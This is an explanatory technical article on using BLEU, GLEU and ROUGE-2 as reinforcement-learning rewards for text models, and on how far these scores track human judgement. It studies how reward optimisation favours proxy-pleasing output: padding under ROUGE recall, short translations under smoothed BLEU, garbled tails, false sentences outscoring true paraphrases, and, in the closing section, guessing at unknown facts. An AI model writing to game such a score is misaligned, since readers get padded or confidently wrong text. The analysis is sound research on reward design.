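# BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE-2 as training rewards, and how well they track human judgement

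## N-gram metrics and how they become rewards

BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE-2 are automatic scores for machine-written text. Each compares a model's text (the output) with a text that someone wrote in advance as a good answer (the reference) by counting the word sequences they share. BLEU comes from machine translation, ROUGE-2 from summarisation, and GLEU, in the sense used here, from Google's translation team. These scores are useful because human ratings are slow and expensive, whereas a program can count matches in thousands of sentences within seconds. From 2015 on, researchers also used the scores as rewards for training neural networks with reinforcement learning. A model writes a text, the metric scores it, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Researchers hope that people will also like the resulting texts better.

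### Counting shared word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model splits text). A bigram is an n-gram of two. Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Friday" and a model's output is "the committee approved the budget on Friday". Five of the output's six bigrams also occur in the reference. The exception is "the budget", because the reference has "new" between those two words.

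Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference, here five of six. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output, here five of seven. Adding unmatched words lowers precision, and omitting content lowers recall.

To keep repetition from distorting either figure, the metrics clip the counts, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference. For example, every word of the output "the the the the" occurs in the reference above, so without clipping its one-word precision would be perfect. Since "the" appears there twice, the output gets credit for two of its four words.

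For the budget sentence, the clipped counts are as follows.

| Length of n-gram | Shared | Total in output | Total in reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All lengths | 16 | 22 | 26 |

### BLEU, ROUGE and Google's GLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2002, as a cheap stand-in for human evaluation of translation systems. It rests on precision. Write $p_n$ for the clipped precision at length n, $c$ for the length of the output in words and $r$ for the length of the reference. Then

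$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right).$$

The second factor of the product is a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any of the four precisions is zero. BP is the brevity penalty, which equals 1 for an output at least as long as the reference and shrinks as the output gets shorter. Without it, the score would favour a model that wrote a few safe words and stopped. In the example the precisions are 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4, with a geometric mean of 0.59. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so the penalty is $e^{1-8/7}$, or 0.87, and BLEU is 0.52.

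When there are several references, BLEU accepts a match with any of them, which allows for some variation in wording. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that its designers intended it for multiple references and large documents. Translation researchers nevertheless often score single sentences against one reference, and many training algorithms need a sentence-level version of the metric.

Chin-Yew Lin's ROUGE, a family of metrics that Lin presented in 2004, serves to compare automatic summaries with summaries by people. It starts from recall, that is, from how much of the human summary turns up in the machine's:

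$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{clipped n-gram matches}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}.$$

ROUGE-2 is the case of bigrams. The budget sentence scores 5/7, or 0.71. Many researchers prefer the F1 version, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which gives 0.77 here. Both versions go by the name ROUGE-2, so it is worth checking which one an experiment used. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained on the recall version.

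ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, rather than n-grams of a fixed length. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the output. All seven words of the example output occur in the reference in the same order, so precision is 1. The missing "new" lowers recall only to 7/8 and the F1 score only to 0.93.

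GLEU is the only one of these metrics that its inventors made for training. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, wanted a reward for individual sentences and found BLEU unsuitable, since it was a measure for whole test sets. Their replacement pools all n-grams of length 1 to 4 and takes the lower of precision and recall. Both fractions have the number of matches $m$ on top, so the lower one is always the one with the larger total underneath:

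$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{m}{N_{\text{output}}},\; \frac{m}{N_{\text{reference}}}\right) = \frac{m}{\max\left(N_{\text{output}},\, N_{\text{reference}}\right)}.$$

In the example, the score is 16/26, or 0.62. It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if the output and reference are swapped. It needs no brevity penalty because an output that is too short already has lower recall. Wu and colleagues report that the score correlates "quite well" with BLEU over a whole test set.

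The same pair of sentences has received five scores between 0.52 and 0.93. Scores from different metrics are not comparable, so a GLEU of 0.6 is not necessarily worse than a ROUGE-2 of 0.7. For training, the absolute score matters much less than how the metric ranks different outputs for the same prompt.

Two other metrics are called GLEU. The first, from *GLEU* (Mutton, Dras and colleagues, 2007), measures only fluency and needs no reference text. It runs each sentence through three grammatical parsers and uses a classifier trained on signs of trouble in the parses, such as the number of words a parser had to delete before it could analyse the sentence. The second, from *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2015), scores grammar correction. It resembles BLEU but also uses the uncorrected sentence, and it deducts points for n-grams that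 the output kept and the reference changed. *GLEU Without Tuning* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2016) revised this metric to remove a weight that users had to retune whenever the number of references changed.

Two metrics are called GLEU, so results for one can be mistaken for results for the other. On the entries to a 2014 grammar-correction contest, the revised version of the GLEU made for that task had a correlation of 0.549 with the human ranking (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), while BLEU had −0.125. This result doesn't show that Google's GLEU measures quality better than BLEU, because Google's is a different metric that ignores the source sentence. From here on, GLEU means Google's metric.

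### One sentence or a whole test set

Published BLEU scores are nearly always corpus-level. The original metric sums the numerators and denominators over all sentences before dividing, according to the code documentation of NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, so a corpus-level score is not the average of the sentence-level scores.

If we add a second sentence to the example, "he resigned yesterday", and the model gets it exactly right, its sentence-level BLEU is still zero without smoothing (a family of small corrections to the counts), because a three-word sentence has no 4-gram to match. The average sentence score falls by half, to 0.26. Corpus-level BLEU instead pools the counts from both sentences. The four precisions become 10/10, 7/8, 4/6 and 1/4, and the brevity penalty compares ten words with eleven, so adding the perfect translation raises the corpus-level score to 0.56.

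GLEU's corpus score also differs from the average of its sentence scores, but by less. NLTK quotes an email from Mike Schuster, one of GLEU's inventors, explaining that the corpus score adds up the matches and the larger of the candidate and reference n-gram totals for each sentence before dividing. This gives long sentences more weight. For the two sentences above, the corpus score is 22/32, or 0.69, while the average is 0.81.

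BLEU pools its statistics over the whole corpus, so its brevity penalty depends on total length, and a wordy translation in one place can make up for a truncated one elsewhere. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues describe three real comparisons of systems in which BLEU gains were "questionable or even absurd". They attribute the problem to the fact that the corpus score can't be broken down into sentence scores.

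Reinforcement learning has to score each text as the model writes it, so a team that wants better corpus-level BLEU must train on a sentence-level substitute. The reward therefore differs from the published metric even before either is compared with human judgement.

### From score to reward

The usual way to train a text generator is maximum likelihood. For a prompt $x$ and a reference $y^*$, the model sees the reference's words up to some point and has to predict the next one. Training minimises

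$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t},\, x\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y^*_{<t}$ for the reference's words before position $t$.

Ranzato and colleagues had two complaints about this. One is that the model learns only from correct beginnings. At test time it must continue from its own words, and after a mistake it is in a situation that training never covered, so errors accumulate. They call this exposure bias. An obvious fix is to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target, but its words and the reference can become misaligned. In their example, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The next target is the fifth word of the reference, "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" a second time.

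They also object that the training loss differs from the score researchers report, because likelihood is computed word by word while BLEU and ROUGE are computed on the finished text. Wu and colleagues add that likelihood training does not teach the model to rank wrong answers. The model is never trained on wrong answers, so training does not push it to give a near miss a higher probability than a bad translation, although BLEU would score the near miss higher.

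Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with the average score of the model's own texts. In the form that Wu and colleagues use, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i}\sum_{y} p_\theta\left(y \mid x_i\right)\, r\left(y,\, y^*_i\right),$$

where $r(y, y^*_i)$ is the metric's score for output $y$ against the reference for prompt $x_i$. The inner sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it in full. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are already $10^{40}$ texts of ten words.

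Nor can one differentiate the metric and follow its slope, as one does with an ordinary loss. BLEU is a count, and a tiny change in the parameters leaves a given text, and therefore its count, exactly as it was. What does change smoothly is the probability of writing that text. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\,r(y, y^*)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right].$$

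This is an average over texts that the model itself writes, and a sample is enough to estimate it. The metric can be any function that returns a number. Methods of this type go by the name of policy gradient ("policy" being the field's word for the model's rule for choosing its next word), and the classic one is Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. It draws one text $y$ and updates the parameters by

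$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\left(r(y, y^*) - b\right)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

with a small step size $\eta$ and a baseline $b$, an estimate of the reward that the model would get on average.

The baseline matters because BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE are never negative. Without it, almost every update would raise the probability of the sampled text, only somewhat less for a poor text than for a good one, and learning would depend on small differences between noisy updates. With it, updates raise the probability of texts that score above the baseline and lower the probability of those that score below it. Subtracting the baseline $b$ does not bias the gradient as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled text. The probabilities of all texts always add up to 1, so the extra term averages out to zero.

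Ranzato and colleagues interpret the update as ordinary likelihood training in which the target is the word the model chose, weighted by $r - b$, instead of the reference's word. If the budget sentence scores a GLEU of 0.62 and the baseline is 0.50, the model moves towards all seven words with a weight of 0.12, including at the step where it made its only mistake by writing "budget" and leaving out "new". A single score for a whole text doesn't show which word was wrong, so it takes many samples to separate the effect of one word from that of its neighbours. Heidelberg University's *RL in NMT*, a critical essay on reinforcement learning in neural machine translation, describes a partial remedy, which is to credit each word with the change in BLEU from adding it to the text.

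For the baseline, Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression to predict the reward from the network's internal state, while Wu and colleagues used the mean score of 15 translations sampled for each sentence. Both groups started from a model that had already gone through likelihood training, and Ranzato's group could not get REINFORCE to converge from a random start. A random model almost never produces text that overlaps with the reference, so nearly all its rewards are alike. Training on the metric therefore shifts probability among texts that a competent model already produces.

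Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides each output's distance from that average by the group's standard deviation, so that output $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

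Wu and colleagues' use of 15 samples was already close to this, but the division is new. It removes the metric's scale, so halving every score would change nothing, and it magnifies small differences when all the outputs in a group score nearly the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods, because a text's weight depends entirely on the others in its group. GRPO is best known for its use in mathematics, where the reward can be very simple. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if a checker finds the final answer equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. An n-gram metric can replace this reward and give graded scores to texts that have no single correct answer.

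### The metric as a proxy

That number is still a proxy, a measurable substitute for people's judgement of quality. An excellent paraphrase can share few bigrams with the reference, and a text that is missing a "not" can share nearly all of them but mean the opposite. This may be tolerable for evaluation, since errors of both kinds can even out over a large test set, and Song and colleagues wrote that BLEU correlates "reasonably well with human judges".

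When Papineni and colleagues first checked BLEU against human ratings, nobody had yet trained a system to score well on it. Reinforcement learning changes a model's writing in whatever direction raises the score, whether or not readers would call the change an improvement. The Google team had an early sign that this could matter when a gain in BLEU from reinforcement learning did not show up in human ratings. DeepSeek's researchers warned of a related problem with reward models, the neural networks that score outputs. An old reward model may no longer suit a model that has changed during training, so they experimented with retraining theirs on fresh outputs as training continued. BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE-2 are fixed formulas and cannot be retrained. The open question is how well these scores still agree with human judgement once a model has learned to write for them.

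## Why four-word matches are unstable in a single sentence

On a short text, BLEU can be zero or quite high depending on where a single error falls. A text of L words has L−1 bigrams but only L−3 4-grams, and a word in the middle belongs to two bigrams and four 4-grams. One wrong word can therefore prevent most of the 4-grams from matching.

Suppose the reference is "she left the letter on the table". One model writes "she left the note on the table" and another writes "she left the letter on the desk". Each has one wrong word, and most readers would probably prefer the first, since a note is much like a letter but "desk" gives the wrong location. BLEU scores the second far higher. All four of the reference's 4-grams contain "letter", so the "note" version has no 4-gram match. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n-grams of one to four words, so the "note" version scores zero.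 The "desk" version loses only the last n-gram of each length. Its precisions are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, and it scores 0.81.

Two wrong words can reduce a ten-word sentence's BLEU score to zero. If the fourth and eighth words are wrong, the correct words form runs of three, three and two, so there is no 4-gram match even though 80% of the words are right. The first 4-gram match also raises the score far more than any later one. With the other precisions held fixed, going from one match to two raises BLEU by 19% (a factor of $2^{1/4}$), whereas going from none to one lifts it from zero.

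### How often a sentence has no match

A toy model gives a rough idea of how common these zeros are. It assumes that the output and reference have the same length and that each output word independently matches the reference word in its position with probability $p = 0.7$. An n-gram matches when all n of its words match.

Let $q_L$ be the probability that a text of L words contains no run of k matching words. A text shorter than k words can't contain such a run, so $q_L = 1$ for $L < k$, and $q_k = 1 - p^k$. After that, adding one more word completes a first run only if the last k words all match, the word just before them does not, and the $L-k-1$ words before that contain no run. Subtracting the probability of this event gives

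$$q_L = q_{L-1} - (1-p)\,p^k\,q_{L-k-1} \qquad (L > k).$$

For 4-grams, $p^4$ is 0.2401 and $(1-p)\,p^4$ is 0.0720. For lengths of four to ten words, the values of $q_L$ are 0.760, 0.688, 0.616, 0.544, 0.472, 0.417 and 0.367. The same recurrence with k set to 2 or 3 gives the other columns below.

| Words in the text | No bigram match | No 3-gram match | No 4-gram match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 45% | 69% |
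| 10 | 1.4% | 14% | 37% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 1.4% | 10% |

A ten-word text has seven 4-grams and would have 1.7 matches on average, yet 37% of such texts would have none. This is because neighbouring 4-grams share three words, so their matches tend to occur together. The texts with at least one match have 2.7 on average.

Real texts may have no 4-gram match less often than the model predicts, because BLEU accepts a match anywhere in the reference, or more often, because a free paraphrase may match far fewer than 70% of the words. The chance depends heavily on that percentage. For ten words, it is 4% if each word matches with probability 0.9, and 75% if the probability is 0.5.

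### What zeros do to training

Policy-gradient training depends on differences between an output's reward and a baseline. Suppose a prompt is hard for the model, so that each output word matches with probability 0.4, and training samples eight ten-word outputs. In the toy model, each output has an 88% chance of scoring zero. All eight score zero 37% of the time, and if the baseline is their average reward, the group then provides no training signal, even if some outputs have most of their words right and others have none. A learned baseline that still predicts a positive reward gives a worse result, because training then lowers the probability of nearly correct outputs as well as nonsense.

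In another 39% of groups, exactly one output scores above zero. GRPO then gives that output a weight of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, and each of the other seven −0.38. These weights are the same whether the nonzero score is 0.05 or 0.9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A single 4-gram match, perhaps a stock phrase such as "at the end of", can therefore determine the whole update.

In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a second network, the critic, to predict the BLEU that a partial translation would go on to receive. A single score at the end of each translation would have given the critic little to learn from, so they rewarded each word with the change in BLEU from adding it. With unsmoothed BLEU, the opening words of a sentence would get no reward, because every partial score is zero until the first 4-gram match is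 complete. To avoid this, they started all n-gram counts from 1 instead of 0. They also multiplied the score by the length of the reference, which gives long sentences more weight. Under GRPO, this multiplication would have no effect within a group, since all the outputs for a prompt share the same reference.

One careful test found little instability left after smoothing. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) used the same smoothed reward to train strong translation models for three language directions. Scoring partial translations changed the final BLEU by at most 0.05 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and adding a learned baseline changed it by at most 0.04. They suggest that a well-trained model concentrates its probability on a few similar translations, so one sample represents the rest fairly well. Their models had already learned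 to translate and their reward had no hard zeros, so the result is not evidence that unsmoothed BLEU would work on short, difficult prompts.

### Smoothing the counts

One way to avoid the zeros would be to stop counting 4-grams. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, give some evidence about how much would be lost. They had a translation system produce 1,024 candidates for each of 872 Chinese sentences, then checked where each metric ranked the human references among them. A good metric should rank the references near the top. Their version of BLEU gave them an average rank of 363 with single words only, 261 with bigrams added, 243 with 3-grams and 237 with 4-grams. Most of the improvement came from bigrams, and the further gain from 4-grams was within the margin of error. In a separate comparison of eight translation systems, however, longer n-grams made BLEU agree better with human ratings of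 fluency and worse with ratings of how much of the meaning survived. The 4-grams do seem to carry information about fluency, at least when averaged over a test set.

Lin and Och's metric had to rank individual sentences, so they kept the 4-grams and changed the counts. For every length above one word, they added 1 to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams in the output:

$$p_n = \frac{m_n + 1}{h_n + 1} \qquad (n > 1),$$

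where $m_n$ is the number of matches and $h_n$ the number of n-grams of length n in the output. They left single words alone, so a text that shares no word with the reference still scores zero.

Researchers have since proposed many variants. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven. The simplest, often called "floor" smoothing, replaces a count of zero with a small constant such as 0.1. "Exponential" smoothing, from the official scoring script of NIST, the US standards agency, uses 1/2 for the first n-gram length without a match, 1/4 for the next, and so on. A third method averages each count with those for the neighbouring lengths, on the grounds that they should be similar. Another extrapolates from shorter n-grams. If precision halves from single words to bigrams, the starting estimate for 3-grams is half the bigram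 precision.

Chen and Cherry tested the smoothing methods on pairs of translations of the same sentence, where people had judged which was better. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do minus the share it orders the other way. When BLEU gave both translations the same score, they counted the pair as half right. For translation into English, tau was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. For translation out of English, it rose from 0.119 to between 0.178 and 0.187.

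Smoothing helps, and any of the seven methods gives most of the improvement, but the scores are still low. A tau of 0.165 means that BLEU matched human judgement on 58% of the pairs. The best smoothing method raised this to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same researchers also used the smoothed scores to tune translation systems, where the choice of method made little difference. In systems with few adjustable weights, no smoothing method differed significantly from another or from no smoothing. With nearly 7,000 features, their best smoothing method beat unsmoothed BLEU in three tests out of four, but in the fourth, unsmoothed BLEU beat every smoothed version. Their set-up made smoothing less necessary, because they computed the expected score over lists of 100 candidates instead of a few samples, and they weighted sentences by length, so the short sentences that most need smoothing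 counted least.

### Smoothing changes what the reward prefers

In reinforcement learning, the smoothing method is part of the reward. The table shows scores for the two earlier outputs and a third, "she left the letter under my chair", in which the first four words are right and the last three are wrong.

| Output | None | Floor (0.1) | Exponential | Add-one (n > 1) | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
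| she left the letter on the desk | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| she left the note on the table | 0 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| she left the letter under my chair | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

All five versions still rank "desk" first, but they rank the other two outputs differently, although "note" has six correct words and "chair" has four. Floor smoothing scores "chair" well above "note", add-one smoothing scores it slightly above, exponential smoothing gives the two exactly equal scores, and averaging scores "note" higher. If a model had sampled only these two outputs, GRPO would train it towards "chair" under floor or add-one smoothing and towards "note" under averaging. Under exponential smoothing, the model would learn nothing because the rewards would be equal.

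Some smoothing methods also change the scores of sentences that have matches at every length. For one such 18-word sentence in NLTK's documentation, BLEU is 0.41 without smoothing, 0.45 with add-one smoothing and 0.49 with averaging. NLTK applies no smoothing unless the user asks for it, so a training script that calls its sentence-level function with the default settings will give zero to any sentence that lacks matches at some length.

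Add-one smoothing also affects translation length. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, investigated why a popular tuning method called PRO (pairwise ranking optimisation) produced translations that were too short. PRO adjusts a translation system's weights so that the system prefers the higher-scoring of two candidates. It scored the candidates with a version of BLEU that added 1 to the counts for word sequences of every length, including single words. On three tuning sets, the resulting translations were 98.1%, 95.8% and 95.2% as long as the references.

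They argue that an extra match implies an extra n-gram in the reference, which would make the reference one word longer, but the brevity penalty still uses the original length. Smoothing therefore raises the precision part of the score and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty counts for relatively less and a shorter translation can score higher. They propose adding 1 to the reference length too. This brought the lengths to 98.8%, 98.7% and 99.1%, and BLEU on separate test sets rose by 0.20, 0.04 and 0.65 points.

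If a ten-word translation has a ten-word reference, deleting a word that is not part of any match raises PRO's smoothed score by 0.2%, assuming the deletion creates no new matches. The gain in precision slightly outweighs the brevity penalty. With 1 added to the reference length, the same deletion lowers the score by 0.9%.

But smoothing can't be the whole cause, because the same deletion raises unsmoothed BLEU by 1.7% if there is a 4-gram match to keep the score above zero. Consistent with this, when Nakov and colleagues turned smoothing off, lengths improved to 98.7% and 97.0% on two of the sets but only to 95.3% on the third.

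The rest of the problem came mostly from scoring sentences one at a time. A sentence scored alone gets no credit for running over its reference length, even when other translations in the set are too short, and the small shortfalls add up. When Nakov and colleagues gave PRO a score that added each candidate's counts to those of a running collection of other translations, the output was exactly 100% of the reference length on all three sets. They also gave the sentence-level score to MIRA, a tuner that normally had no length problem, and its translations became too short as well, though less so than PRO's. The reward was therefore the main cause, and the tuning method made the problem worse.

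These were older statistical systems, and a neural model trained by reinforcement learning may respond differently. PRO did not always err in the same direction, since Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) note that it could also produce "pathologically long" translations. Nakov and colleagues suggest trying several corrections and keeping the one that brings the ratio of output length to reference length closest to 1, advice that carries over easily to neural models.

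### Smoothing and tokenisation in recent reward code

Recent implementations offer the same smoothing methods but don't all count the same units. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) computes a separate BLEU for each output on the graphics processor during training, up to 40 times faster than NLTK does on an ordinary processor. It supports floor, exponential and add-k smoothing (add-one with an adjustable constant), and its scores match NLTK's to within a millionth when both receive the same input.

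When the score is computed on the model's own tokens, which are often fragments of words, a "4-gram" may cover fewer than four words. If the tokenizer splits a rare surname into four pieces, getting the name right is enough for a 4-gram match, and getting it wrong can prevent seven 4-grams from matching. Zeros become rarer, but the reward depends partly on how the tokenizer divides words. Filipek recommends using such scores only for comparisons during development with one fixed tokenizer, and using a standard text-based program for published results.

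In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with GRPO, using a smoothed BLEU reward with text-based scoring. They used the 13a tokenizer from the NIST script, which they suspect handles equations and languages without spaces between words poorly. They used Hugging Face's BLEU implementation but recommend the much faster SacreBLEU for future work.

SacreBLEU, the usual program for published scores, uses 13a tokenization and exponential smoothing by default. According to the code in sacrebleu's *bleu.py*, those defaults still give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero, because exponential smoothing can replace a missing 4-gram match only if the output is long enough to contain a 4-gram. The `effective_order` option leaves out n-gram lengths longer than the output, so the same answer gets full marks. SacreBLEU's recommended setting for single sentences has this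 option on, but it is off by default.

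## What BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE-2 each reward

Smoothing keeps BLEU above zero, but it does not determine which texts score highly. Training pushes a model toward text that its reward scores highly, so it helps to compare the three scores on the same few sentences. In this example, the reference is again the budget sentence, in lower case, "the committee approved the new budget on friday", and a model has produced three outputs.

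- A, with the right meaning: "the committee passed the new budget friday"
- B, with the wrong meaning: "the committee rejected the new budget on friday"
- C, which is A with a garbled tail: "the committee passed the new budget friday budget on friday"

### The worked example

The table shows how many of each output's n-grams match the reference. Clipping affects only C, which contains "budget" and "friday" twice but gets credit for each only once.

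| Length of n-gram | A | B | C | Total in reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 5 |
| All lengths | 10 of 22 | 17 of 26 | 14 of 34 | 26 |

These counts give the following scores.

| Score | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (garbled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
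| BLEU, add-one (n > 1) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| GLEU | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Every score ranks B above A, even though B reports the opposite of what happened. GLEU and both versions of ROUGE-2 also rank the garbled C above A. Unsmoothed BLEU gives both A and C a zero, and with add-one smoothing their scores differ by only 0.005.

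Neither "passed" nor "rejected" matches "approved", so each verb loses the same nine n-grams. B leads only because A omits the word "on", which loses another seven matches. With "on" included, A would have exactly B's score on all five measures. None of the scores can distinguish a synonym of "approved" from its opposite.

In a GRPO group of these three outputs, A would get a negative weight under all five rewards. With GLEU, the weights are −0.82 for A, 1.41 for B and −0.59 for C. With ROUGE-2 recall, they are −1.41 for A and 0.71 for both B and C, so training would move the model equally towards the false sentence and the garbled one.

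A second reference can help. If someone also supplies "the committee passed the new budget on friday", and each output keeps the higher of its two scores, as Lin does in *ROUGE*, A's GLEU rises to 0.73 while B's stays at 0.65. On ROUGE-2 recall, A only ties B at 0.71. Someone must also have thought of "passed" in advance, and training sets often have one reference per prompt.

### Partial matches and word order

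GLEU pools all the n-grams, so any extra match is worth the same amount, here 1/26, as long as the output is no longer than the reference. Six of A's ten matches are single words, and these are enough to distinguish A from an output that shares nothing with the reference. This gives GLEU an advantage on short texts, because unsmoothed BLEU gives both outputs zero.

ROUGE-2 gives no credit for isolated words. The word "friday" is correct in A, but it adds nothing to the score because the two texts share neither "budget friday" nor "on friday".

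Bigram overlap is also a weak measure of word order across a whole sentence. The sentence "on friday the new budget approved the committee" is nonsense, but it contains five of the reference's seven bigrams, so its ROUGE-2 recall is 0.71, the same as B's. Its GLEU is 0.54, well above A's 0.38. Unsmoothed BLEU gives both it and A zero. With add-one smoothing, the nonsense sentence scores 0.43 and A scores 0.37.

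Lin gives a similar example. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, ROUGE-2 assigns equal scores to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", because "the gunman" is the only bigram each shares with the reference. GLEU gives both 0.40, since each has three matching words and one matching bigram. Unsmoothed BLEU is zero for both.

Lin used the example to argue for ROUGE-L, which gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.50. On the budget example, though, ROUGE-L F1 is 0.80 for the clean sentence (A), 0.88 for the false one (B) and 0.78 for the garbled one (C). The false sentence still ranks first, and sensitivity to word order doesn't help because the error is a single wrong word in the right position.

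### Writing more, less or the same thing twice

To isolate the effect of length, start with an output identical to the reference, which scores 1 on everything, and then alter it.

| Change to the perfect output | BLEU | GLEU | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the last two words | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Add two unmatched words at the end | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.88 |
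| Write the whole sentence twice | 0.44 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.64 |

ROUGE-2 recall does not penalize length. Its denominator is the number of bigrams in the reference, so extra text can never lower the score and may add another match. Repeating a phrase has no effect on the score. The best strategy is therefore to write up to the length limit and include many different phrases that the reference might contain.

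*Reinforced Abstractive Summarization with Adaptive Length Controlling* (2021) describes this pattern in summarisation, where a recall reward leads to long summaries and a precision reward to short ones. F1 balances the two, but a low F1 can come from either padding or omission, so it cannot show whether a summary is too long. The association between length and ROUGE also appears without reinforcement learning. In *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores came from PEGASUS, an existing model, and were also the longest. They averaged about 193 words, which the researchers considered excessive.

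Ranzato and colleagues directly compared BLEU and ROUGE-2 recall as rewards. They trained models to write headlines of about ten words from the first sentences of news articles.

| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 8.16 | 13.01 |
| BLEU reward | 9.32 | 15.1 |
| ROUGE-2 reward | 5.80 | 16.22 |

Training on BLEU raised both BLEU and ROUGE-2. Training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 slightly more but lowered BLEU well below its starting point. A plausible explanation is that the headlines got longer, which would lower BLEU's precision without reducing ROUGE-2 recall.

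GLEU does charge for padding, but the charge depends on how good the output already is. While an output is shorter than the reference, the denominator is the reference's total, and an extra word is free. Beyond that point, each extra word adds four n-grams to the denominator. If the word brings $k$ new matches, the score changes from $m/N$ to $(m+k)/(N+4)$, which is an improvement whenever

$$\frac{k}{4} > \frac{m}{N}.$$

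An extra word raises GLEU if the share of its n-grams that match exceeds the current score. This is why C scores higher than A. A is one word short, so adding "budget" doesn't lower its score. The next two words, "on" and "friday", each add two matches, a share of 0.5. That exceeds A's score of 0.38, so GLEU rises to 0.40 and then to 0.41. Adding words with the same share of matches would lower the score of an output above 0.5. GLEU therefore discourages padding in good outputs but can encourage it in poor ones, which are common on prompts that are hard for the model.

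Outputs similar to C occur in practice. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (2018) shows captions that break off in a badly formed phrase but still score highly on CIDEr, the n-gram caption metric used as the reward. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) found short, truncated sentences towards the end of summaries from a model trained with a ROUGE reward. Neither experiment used GLEU, so they do not show how often a GLEU-trained model would add such an ending.

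BLEU penalizes leaving out two correct words slightly more than adding two wrong ones. But a model cannot predict exactly which words will match, and experiments have mostly found that sentence-level BLEU leads to short outputs. Nakov and colleagues showed that output length depends closely on the formula. When they let the brevity factor rise above 1 for long outputs, which turned the penalty into a bonus, translations on two tuning sets went from 4.2% and 4.8% too short to 2.4% and 3.3% too long.

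### Guessing and common words

A cautious writer who did not know how the committee had voted might say that it "considered" the budget. That would be true, but the sentence would get exactly the same scores as B, because "considered" does not match "approved".

Leaving out the verb scores little better than getting it wrong. The sentence "the committee the new budget on friday" also has a GLEU of 0.65 and a ROUGE-2 recall of 0.71. A wrong guess scores no lower than a gap on these two measures, so guessing raises the expected score however unlikely the guess is to be right. BLEU is 0.61 with the verb missing, 0.59 with a wrong verb and 1 with the right one, so guessing helps if the chance of being right is above about 5%. For ROUGE-2 F1 the threshold is 19%. All of these rewards encourage a model to guess at facts it does not know.

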